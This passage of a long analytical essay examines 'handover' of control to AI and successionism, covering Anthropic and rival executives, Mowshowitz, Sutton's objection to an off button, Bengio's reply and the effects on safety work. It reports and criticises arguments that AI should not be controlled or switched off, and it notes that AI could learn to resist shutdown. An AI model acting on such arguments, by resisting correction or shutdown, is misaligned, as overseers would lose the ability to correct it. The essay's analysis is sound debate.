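The second step is doubtful. People might still be better than machines at knowing what customers want, or customers might prefer to deal with people. Governments can also change the incentives. If the law requires a human to approve every large investment, a firm that obeys it won't lose business to domestic rivals, though it might lose some to foreign ones. That may be why Ball wants countries to cooperate. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September he called for an end to the AI "race" and asked why he should envy another country for being faster at building machines that it can't control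 either.

Ball leaves open whether losing control would make us miserable. If the machines cared about us, we might benefit greatly from their work. We could also become irrelevant, or a few people might hold enormous power over everyone else. All these outcomes fit the consensus because human primacy ends in each of them.

But "consensus" is a slightly misleading word for this, because it covers both a forecast and a preference. Researchers who expect to lose control of the future and dread it don't agree about much with colleagues who look forward to it. Ball told Axios that people who hold the view "don't always think it's good", though some do.

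People have understandable reasons to leave either opinion unsaid. An engineer who builds software to negotiate contracts can do his job without a view on who should run the economy, and if he has one, he may expect the public to hate it.

Ball's answer is what he calls "human chauvinism". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* reports that he told his Harvard audience that humans are entitled to stay in charge because they built society and its institutions. In his view, AIs may join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. Successionists who accuse people of speciesism would probably call this an example of it, and Ball doesn't seem to mind.

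The Harvard Salient likes his conclusion but finds the remedies unattractive. It says he would restrict the most dangerous kinds of AI through incentives and agreements with companies, limit some information to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalise the industry. The Salient suggests that people accept the silent consensus partly because nobody has offered them a more appealing future. That could be true of some, but the AI builder Ruxandra Teslo met in San Francisco didn't find the prospect appealing at all.

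### Resignation and hope

The builder told Teslo that rule by an AI was still much better than the outcome he feared most, which was everyone dying. She was struck by how casually he said this. Many people she met in the city considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possible outcomes.

Teslo also spoke to the New York Times about handover. In her summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, she said that people who build AI feel helpless, and that some want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic similarly when he resigned, saying that its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026).

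These people see handover as the lesser evil. Scott Alexander is more hopeful. His essay *Against Against Handover* describes several forms handover could take, and Teslo thinks he favours the one Alexander calls "God". If we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

The sensible idea behind this is that if an AI really wanted what we want and was much wiser than we are, overruling it would usually get us less of what we want.

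But the patient can choose another surgeon next time. Teslo doubts that we could ever be sure an AI was benevolent. If we could take back control, we might survive being wrong, but after a permanent handover we could not correct the mistake. She also asks where most of humanity would get to consent. The staff of one company might conclude that their AI was aligned, and eight billion other people would have to live with the result.

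Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. Ball told Axios that the view favoring handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. A plausible reason is that people who think humans can't control a superintelligence for long will care a great deal about whether it is kind.

In a New York Times essay that appeared in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* ("Artificial intelligence can make us richer than ever"), Ezra Klein compares handing control to AI to a bargain with China. He asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China the world's leading power by a huge margin. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and a life of luxury without having to work, but they could never undo the decision. Klein thinks the future many technologists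 hope for is a more extreme version of this, with AI in China's place.

The example shows that people can care about control even when giving it up would make them richer. But it doesn't separate control over the direction of the world from control over one's own country. Danes have never had the first kind, and most of them seem fairly content, partly because they can still elect and remove their own government. People would lose much less in a handover that left them in charge of their towns and countries than in one that left them in charge of nothing.

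Klein says he has often heard people at AI companies describe a future without jobs. Coxon went on *The Daily Show* to warn that AI might kill everyone, but he also told Jon Stewart that he believed in the promised utopia, in which machines would do all the work and real people would share the profits. That future wouldn't necessarily mean handing control to AI, because people could still decide how to share the profits. So someone can expect the end of work without supporting rule by AI.

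### What Axios reported about Anthropic

On 25 November, Axios reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view that its sources called common inside Anthropic. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the view is that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* gives a stronger version. According to its summary, the sources said that some employees associated with Dario Amodei had agreed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

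These claims are very different. Almost everyone accepts the first. Mowshowitz points out that he was giving an AI some decision-making power as he wrote, because it was working on his code. The second is a real form of handover, and it would be important news if most of Anthropic believed it.

The report doesn't establish that. The sources were anonymous, and neither summary gives the number of people they were describing or explains how they knew. "A consensus among some employees" could describe a small group of friends. The sources also may not have been neutral. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" here largely signals a line that often comes from OpenAI.

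Still, it would be surprising if nobody at Anthropic held the view. Teslo heard it from many people in San Francisco, and Ball says it is common among people who work on AI safety, many of whom work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz also found a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that suggests to him that its writer was thinking along these lines. He doubts the slide went through full corporate approval, and it wasn't a statement by Amodei.

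### Amodei's denial

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has repeatedly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei then wrote on X that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints the post in full.

Amodei's main argument is an old one against dictators. For thousands of years, people have claimed that an autocrat would govern better or faster than a democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. It directly counters the hopeful case for handover, since it would rule out giving control even to a wise and benevolent AI unless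 people had a legitimate way to govern it.

He also says he has never been afraid to argue for unpopular views, so he would have argued for this one if he held it. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could help citizens find common ground and settle disputes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned about AI companies seizing power, and he says this warning includes a company that seizes power and gives it to its AI.

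Amodei then distinguishes governing the world from doing particular tasks. He has mixed views about letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. Automation could save many lives but could also destroy jobs too fast, and people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if a machine would do them better. He is warier of letting AI build the next generation of AI, and says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision.

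The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP report, notes that he didn't address some earlier remarks. In February he had said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This fits his distinction well enough, because giving AI a task such as braking a car doesn't mean letting it govern. His late 2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around is harder to reconcile with what he says now, though he was forecasting this rather than recommending it.

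AFP also cites Anthropic's share-sale documents, in which the company said that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei says this process may need limits, but he hasn't said where they should be.

The distinction between tasks and government is reasonable for any one task, but Ball's argument is about the effect of delegating thousands of them. A mayor might start by asking an AI which bridges to repair. If it is usually right, she might also ask it about schools the next year, and then about the police. She would still sign every order, and the voters could still remove her. But if neither she nor any of her opponents could understand how the city works without the AI, the next mayor would sign the same orders, and control of the city would have passed to the AI without any single decision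 to hand it over.

Amodei could reply that voters can choose to stop at bridges. They can, as long as they notice in time and the neighbouring cities don't race ahead. His denial shows what he thinks should happen, and there is no strong reason to think he is lying, but it doesn't explain how a democracy would keep control of decisions its citizens can no longer follow.

### The rivals

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic by writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control and voice was "a terrible sales pitch". Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", which NDTV Profit takes as a warning.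 It is also quite a good description of a handover that goes well, since most Labradors are well cared for but don't make the family's decisions.

Altman and Wang both compete with Anthropic, which had made a record-setting stock market debut a week before Amodei's post. The companies had been quarrelling in public for months. In May, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described their leaders as splitting into "warring camps" over whether AI would eliminate much white-collar work or boost it. Yeni Şafak reports that competitors privately worried that talk of giving up control would increase the political backlash against AI.

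So all these statements are what we'd expect given the companies' interests. Even an executive who favored handing control to AI would have good reason to denounce the idea in November 2026. Altman and Wang gave up nothing by saying what they did, though they may well mean it.

Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since every large AI company is selling systems that do more of people's work with less supervision. If OpenAI or Meta had kept a human in charge of some profitable task that Anthropic automated, that would be better evidence that they disagreed with Anthropic about control. Amodei says that Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let its models run autonomous weapons, and that no other AI company did the same. That is stronger evidence than a post on X, though it concerns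 only one use of AI and relies on the word of Amodei, whose own sincerity is in question.

The researchers were more specific than the executives, and the two best known come from rival companies. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, denied and disavowed the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, also wants humans to keep control and has proposed a way to do it. In Mowshowitz's summary, well-behaved AIs would monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned AI became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak says we are not on course to achieve this. It would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

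### "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz thinks that Barak's proposal is among the better ones and still illustrates the problem. His own argument is roughly this:

1. If companies build superintelligent AI, somebody or something will have to direct it.
2. Every suggested alternative to letting the AIs take charge is either worse than handover or so unstable that it would fall apart.
3. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligence.
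4. The companies are trying to build it anyway, and most of them reject handover.
5. So they have no plan for what happens next. They improve their methods bit by bit, talk about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, works out the rest.

He accepts that Amodei has consistently asked for democratic control, but isn't sure what it would mean in practice. Voters in one country could elect a government that supervised a superintelligence, but they would need some way to tell whether the AI was obeying, and to stop it if it wasn't.

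The second step is the most open to challenge, and Mowshowitz qualifies it with "as far as I can tell". People have often built workable institutions without a design that would have convinced a sceptic beforehand. A company could also reasonably say that it doesn't need a complete plan yet, because it will learn more from the next few systems.

That reply gets weaker as the systems get closer. Developers can sincerely say they don't want to hand over control, but if they keep passing up chances to change course, other people will stop caring what they want. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up bringing the machine future about faster and giving more of themselves to it.

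If Mowshowitz is right, the number of people who say they support handover may not matter much, because a company could drift into one even if every employee opposed it. Explaining why people believe in handover would then be different from explaining why it happened.

### From handover to successionism

There are a few reasons to think that accepting handover could make successionism easier to accept. Both views can rest on the belief that nobody can stop superintelligence, and in experiments people warmed slightly to outcomes they thought likely. Handover also gives up a ground for objecting to replacement. Suppose that we ask an aligned AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, and after a century it concludes that humanity should gently die out. Someone who trusted its judgement about everything else would have to explain why this was the exception. (He could say that an AI which reached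 that conclusion was never aligned, but he would no longer be in a position to do much about it.)

There is also reason to expect the opposite. Teslo's builder preferred rule by AI because he thought it was better than everyone dying. Someone who accepts handover to avoid extinction is unlikely to come to welcome extinction unless his reasons change.

Handover may compete with successionism as a source of comfort. The imaginary engineer with a daughter could lower his dissonance to 5/15, or 0.33, by becoming a successionist, and the remaining conflict was about her. If he instead believes that a kind AI will look after her, he may only mind that she will have no say in the future. If that counts for 2 instead of 5, his dissonance is 2/12, or about 0.17. He can still think of himself as a hero building something wonderful, and he doesn't have to hope that his family line ends. This could help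 explain why Teslo met so many more supporters of handover than successionists. It wouldn't explain the resigned builder, who didn't seem to get much comfort from his belief.

The evidence for a link between the two views comes from a few individuals and is mixed. The influential man who took a walk with Jasmine Sun imagined people living pleasantly without power, and was far more interested in the AIs than in the people. Alexander has defended a form of handover and, under strict conditions, AI successors. But he wrote about successors two years earlier, so handover can't have been his first step toward accepting them. More likely, both opinions come from a belief that a sufficiently good AI could be trusted with things that matter. Teslo supports neither view, and she treats the people who welcome extinction as a separate group from those she hopes to persuade.

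Even if every successionist favoured handing control to AI, most supporters of handover might not be successionists. For example, if 30 per cent of AI researchers favoured handover and 3 per cent favoured replacing humans with AI (both figures are invented), nine in ten supporters of handover would not be successionists.

A survey could ask supporters of handover whether they would want humans to stay in charge if that were safe. This would separate people who are resigned to handover from those who want it. Teslo's builder would presumably say yes. Anyone who says no thinks AI ought to direct the future even when we don't need it to, which is much closer to what Daniel Faggella means by a worthy successor. If supporting handover leads people towards successionism, those who say no should be the most likely to become successionists, and researchers could test this by surveying them again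 a few years later.

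## What the view does to safety work

Someone who thinks AI should direct the future, even if humans could safely do it themselves, will disagree with much of today's safety research, in which researchers look for ways to make AI follow human wishes and to correct it or switch it off. If a good successor matters more than human survival, that work may look like a mistake or even an injustice.

Successionists who say this are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that they have caused a company to test a model less, hire fewer safety researchers or release something too early.

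### Sutton's off button

Landymore reports that Richard Sutton complained to the Wall Street Journal that people discussing AI just assume we want to control it. Sutton compared AI to a child whose parents wouldn't want an off button. He also said that there is nothing "sacred" about humans, and that most species go extinct. He told Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness can go on "without meat humans".

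His remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. What matters about humanity is its intelligence and consciousness, and these don't need human bodies.
2. Machines could carry them on, perhaps much further than we could.
3. Keeping such machines under our control would hold them back, and would treat them as slaves.
4. So we shouldn't insist on controlling them.

If this is right, a researcher who spends ten years making AI obey people has spent ten years designing handcuffs.

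But the comparison with children doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Parents control their children a great deal. They lock the medicine cupboard and keep the car keys until the child has passed a driving test. They don't need an off button partly because one badly behaved child can't kill everybody. Switching off an AI also needn't be like killing a child, because the company can save a copy and restart it later. Even if the AI were conscious, this might be closer to a general anaesthetic.

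Elon Musk used the same comparison in court in April 2026 but drew a different lesson from it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he likened AI to a "very smart child" that you can't control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good. On this view, the eventual loss of control is a reason to do more safety work now, because the teaching should happen before AI grows up.

### Bengio's reply

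Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Lovely that Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page want to play "dice with humanity's future". He thought this should be a crime. When Lovely asked what he would outlaw, Bengio said any attempt to make AIs that could overpower us and would have "their own self-interest by design".

Bengio would not make it illegal to hold Sutton's opinion or give a talk about it. He also doesn't need to show that Sutton is wrong about what matters in the universe, because when someone gambles with other people's lives without their consent, it hardly matters how good the gambler's judgment is. Sutton could answer that every generation gambles with the future when it has children, but ordinary parents don't expose everyone else to the risk of extinction.

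The weak part of Bengio's proposal is the phrase "by design". He fears that AI could improve itself until it became in effect a new species, and he points out that humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, mostly by accident. AI might become dangerous by accident too. A company could train a system to finish long projects, and the system might learn to resist being shut down because it can't finish a project while it is off. Nobody would have designed the system to protect itself, so the company could truthfully say it had broken no law.

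His proposed law would cover a committed successionist who set out to build an independent superintelligence. It might do little about companies that try to make obedient machines and fail. By most estimates of how common successionism is, these companies would outnumber the committed successionists.

### Why a successionist should want safety work

Someone who wants AI to be a worthy successor has a strong reason to care about safety work, because a careless process could easily produce an unworthy one. The argument against control is therefore narrower than an argument against safety work in general, though the two are easily confused.

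The successor might have no experiences, and it might be unable to look after itself. If we replaced everyone with copies of a chatbot from 2024, the power would soon fail and the chatbots would stop running.

A superintelligence might also competently pursue the wrong goal. Its makers might decide that complexity is what gives the universe value, and build it to create as much complexity as possible. A standard mathematical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given string of symbols. Random noise scores highest because it has no pattern that would let a shorter program produce it. The superintelligence could therefore meet its goal by filling the galaxy with static. Maximizing entropy would be no better, since a universe at maximum entropy would have nothing going on in it.

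Successionists also face an alignment problem. They want AI to pursue something other than human wishes, but they still have to work out what that is, get the AI to pursue it, and check that they succeeded.

The off button is useful to successionists as well. In the earlier example, a future run by humans was worth 1, a worthy successor 10 and an unworthy one nothing, and 15 per cent of the successors we might build would be worthy. Building one without testing it therefore has an expected value of 1.5. Suppose every worthy AI would pass a test that 80 per cent of unworthy ones would fail. Out of 100 candidates, all 15 worthy ones would pass, along with 17 of the 85 unworthy ones, so an AI that passed would have a 15/32, or about 47 per cent, chance of being worthy. If developers could reject each failure and try again until an AI passed, the expected value would rise to about 4.7, ignoring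 any losses from the delay.

These numbers are invented, but the higher figure depends on someone being able to switch off an AI that fails the test. Otherwise the test serves no purpose. A successionist who followed Sutton in refusing to have an off button would give up about two-thirds of the expected value in this example.

A careful successionist would therefore want many of the same things as other safety researchers, including ways to find out an AI's actual goals. This fits Daniel Faggella's description of his San Francisco symposium as, if anything, advocacy for slowing down.

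The two would disagree after the test. Successionists would want to remove the button once they trusted the machine, and they would give up less to keep humans alive. If a safeguard were certain to protect humanity but delayed a worthy successor by a hundred years, most people would accept it without hesitation, whereas a successionist might ask how many wonderful machine lives the delay would prevent.

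Successionists may also see less reason to work on AI safety. If AI killed us all, the AIs would still exist, whereas an asteroid would leave nobody. A utilitarian who thinks the AIs' lives might go well will therefore regard extinction by AI as a smaller loss. This doesn't mean he should ignore the risk, since the AIs' lives might be terrible or they might not feel anything. But he needs an extra argument to conclude that extinction by AI would be as bad as extinction by asteroid.

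### The insult that supposedly started OpenAI

The most famous story about successionism's influence on an institution is that it led to OpenAI's founding. Musk told it again when he sued the company, its head Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman for abandoning their original non-profit mission. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes his testimony. Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. By Musk's account, he called that insane and Page called him a speciesist.

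"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the court. He wanted to create the opposite of Google and decided that meant an open-source non-profit.

This is Musk's account, and he had a lot at stake. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the speciesist anecdote an "oft-told story", so Musk may well have polished it over time.

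Another witness, Max Tegmark, wrote in *Life 3.0* that he heard Page argue at Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore takes the quotation from the Wall Street Journal. Tegmark's account makes it more likely that Page held a view of this kind, but calling digital life desirable isn't quite the same as saying that it would be fine for everyone to die. None of these accounts comes from Page himself.

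Roytburg adds that Page predicted AI would bring utopia. This could fit with the rest of Musk's story. Page may have expected AI to be good for people, and told Musk, when pressed, that he could tolerate it replacing them. In that case, he had no plan to bring replacement about. Understandably, this didn't reassure Musk, since Page ran the company with the best chance of building such AI.

But Musk's account leaves out a lot of what led to OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, evidence filed before the trial showed that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven companies of Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg. Their concern thus extended to Zuckerberg, who, as far as we know, hadn't called anyone a speciesist. In a 2023 post that Lovely quotes, Altman also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, with a "critical"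 role in the decision to start OpenAI.

Page's remark probably mattered because of Google's lead in AI. Musk presumably would not have helped found OpenAI if someone with no influence over AI had said the same thing. The remark may still have made a difference, because Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million and says he recruited one of its most important researchers, Ilya Sutskever, from Google. He testified that Page never spoke to him again after that.

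The trial didn't settle any of this. On 18 May the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation because he had sued too late. They didn't rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A ruling on the merits wouldn't have required them to decide what Page said at a party either, because the complaint was about OpenAI's turn to profit.

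If the story is true, its effect on safety was the opposite of what anyone intended. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports a July interview with the editor of The Economist, in which Musk said that founding OpenAI, followed by Anthropic's split from it, had accelerated the race he had hoped to slow down. Page's comment would then have sped up AI mainly by frightening Musk, who disagreed with it.

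That would be a real effect of successionism, but persuading engineers to care more about humanity wouldn't reduce it. Musk cared about humanity, and he responded by helping to start a competitor. He now owns another, xAI, which he conceded in court is run for profit. The judge remarked on the irony of his building a company in a field he said might kill us all.

### What people can say at work

Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that successionism isn't common in the AI companies, but that it makes it very hard to progress on policy and "the safety conversation". People can't easily discuss how to keep humans in control of governments if some of them don't agree that humans should be. Disagreement about whether we can choose which technologies to build, or whether what happens to people should be at the centre of the discussion, causes the same difficulty.

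Successionist views could plausibly delay safety decisions. For example, a company might hold a meeting to decide whether an AI system should run part of its research without supervision. Most people there want to know how likely it is to go wrong, but someone senior asks whether they should assume that human supervision is good. The question might be sincere, and even interesting, but the meeting ends without a decision.

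But this is Sun's impression, and she doesn't describe a policy that failed this way. People often agree on a policy for different reasons. A successionist who wants a worthy successor and a mother who wants her children to grow up could both vote for another six months of testing.

Sun's reporting from Washington also gives some reason for optimism. Earlier in 2026, she found policymakers who thought of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together without understanding them. When she returned about a month later, they were scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. There may be successionists in the think tanks, but they haven't stopped politicians from taking an interest.

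She says that if the insult "doomer" makes caution seem low-status, some talented young people who might have worked on making AI safe will work on making it more powerful instead. She also says the insult has been extremely effective in the Washington policy debate.

People don't need to be successionists to call others "doomers." An investor who thinks AI will cure cancer and that humans will always be in charge can use the word too. If every successionist in California changed their mind, the insult would probably be just as effective. The harm it does to safety work therefore comes from accelerationism, and from successionism only to the extent that successionists help make caution unfashionable.

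Successionists can face pressure too. Michael Druggan left xAI in 2025 after posting about human survival. The timing doesn't prove that the posts were the reason. If they were, his former colleagues may have learned to keep such views to themselves, especially since the company's owner has told a court about his quarrel with Page.

Many people will think an AI company should penalize successionist views, just as a hospital wouldn't be keen to employ a surgeon who was relaxed about whether his patients lived. But a company that punishes employees for saying they are successionists may find it harder to learn which of them are. One engineer who believes an AI has a right to be free, and who has access to the system that contains it, might do more harm than a hundred who only argue about it. None of the people who describe successionists at AI companies report that anyone has tried to free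 an AI. The risk would be a reason to require two people to approve sensitive changes, a safeguard that doesn't depend on employees' opinions or their honesty about them.

### Caring about AI without wanting it to take over

Some people who object to controlling AI are worried about AI welfare, or how well an AI system's existence goes for the system itself. If future systems can suffer, it would be wrong to make them suffer for no good reason. Vox describes successionists as going further and objecting even to aligning machines with human values.

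Someone can want AI systems to have decent lives and also want humans to go on having them, just as people can campaign for better treatment of animals without wanting animals to hold power over humans. Concern for AI welfare may even lead people to oppose what successionists hope for. If we can't tell whether a machine is in pain, one sensible response is not to build such machines in large numbers.

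Successionists don't have to care about AI welfare either. For example, someone can want the universe to use up free energy as fast as possible without caring how the machines feel.

Some safety measures might harm a conscious AI. Researchers deceive models to see how they behave, monitor them constantly and shut them down. One participant in a LessWrong discussion wondered what would happen if keeping humans in control caused AI systems enormous suffering. This is a fair question, and safety researchers shouldn't dismiss it just because successionists might ask it too. But changing the tests, or no longer building systems that might suffer, could address the problem, and either would be a more sensible first step than handing control of the world to AI.

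One could separate the two groups by asking whether they would be satisfied if humans could guarantee good lives for AI systems while remaining in charge. People who care only about welfare would be satisfied, but a successionist would not.

Treating concern for AI welfare and successionism as the same view damages both debates. If a researcher wants to study whether training hurts a model, colleagues may suspect her of wanting humanity gone, and she may choose an easier subject. We would then know less about whether these systems can suffer, which matters whether or not we think AI should replace us. Successionists, meanwhile, can accuse their critics of being indifferent to suffering, which is a better argument than their own. A critic may respond by insisting that no machine could ever feel anything, which he can't know.

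### Safety budgets and release dates

None of the accounts discussed here cites a study linking successionist beliefs to a company's safety budget, staffing or release decisions. Sun relies on conversations, and Musk's testimony is about how one company began.

Lovely wrote in 2024 that orders of magnitude more money and people went into making AI powerful than into making it safer or less biased. He mostly blames competition for profit, which leads companies to cut corners on safety to gain market share. Even a company whose staff cared deeply about humanity could end up with the same budget if its investors were impatient and its rivals were about to release a product.

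The best-known successionists also tend not to be the people who set these budgets. By the time Lovely wrote about him, Sutton had joined the start-up Keen AGI, whose founder, John Carmack, described its mission as "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science!" The slogan doesn't sound cautious, but it isn't an argument for replacing humans.

Comparing companies would hardly help, because there are only a handful of leading ones and they differ in too many ways. If the two with the most successionists also spent the least on safety, that could easily be coincidence. Researchers might learn more by studying a single company. They could privately survey managers about their views on AI replacing humanity, then see who voted to delay a release after a safety test went badly. If successionist managers were more willing to release than colleagues who thought the risk was just as high, that would be evidence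 that the belief mattered. If both groups voted to release whenever a rival announced a new model, the belief probably wouldn't be the thing to worry about.

A company's average opinion could also be irrelevant. A thousand engineers might care deeply about human survival while the person who sets the release date is indifferent to it, or the reverse. Founders and board members are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, and a study that left them out could miss most of the effect.

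### What people propose to do about it

Jan Kulveit calls for ideologies that favour humanity without denying what AI can do. Such ideologies would be useful for safety work even if hardly anyone is a successionist. A safety team that justifies its existence by saying that machines will never really think has to find a new justification whenever a machine does something impressive.

Sigal Samuel thinks that opposing successionists won't stop them from winning followers unless someone also offers a better vision. In Vox, she looks for one in a revised humanism. Humanists usually find value in fixed human traits and want technology to cure our diseases but not to alter us. Her example is Pope Leo, who calls on people in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human". Samuel objects that humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which changed the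 shape of our jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the usual view "the naive version of humanism".

Samuel's alternative is to ask anyone who says that a more valuable species should replace us whom it would be more valuable to. She thinks that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to people who claim to speak for the cosmos. It is less effective against a successionist who thinks that AIs will be someone too, since he can say that they will be valuable to themselves. Samuel's argument allows us to care about our own survival, but she still needs a further argument about what we would owe to machines that cared about theirs.

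Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" and rejects the idea that it is harmless marketing. She argues that this way of talking erases what is most important about being human. People who get used to ranking humans and machines on one scale may well find it natural that whoever ranks highest should take over. Her point doesn't have to depend on AI being bad at things. Calculators have been better than us at long division for decades, and nobody thinks they should take over. But if what she values turned out to be a skill that machines later acquired, she would be in the same position as the naive humanists.

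Other people just argue with successionists, often on LessWrong. One critic there said that people are entitled to defend their place in the world without first proving that the universe is better off with them in it. A commenter replied that the founders of AI companies could say the same about their businesses, and a superintelligence could say it about the galaxy. The reply shows that a right to pursue your own goals has to come with limits on what you can do to others. Those limits count against the founders, because eight billion people who want to stay alive haven't agreed to take part in the experiment.

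Another commenter, who also rejects successionism, had hoped for a thoughtful critique of it and complained that the author kept presenting successionist ideas as obviously wrong. The complaint matters because an engineer who is half persuaded by Sutton, and who gets only disgust when he asks what is wrong with the argument, may decide that nobody has an answer.
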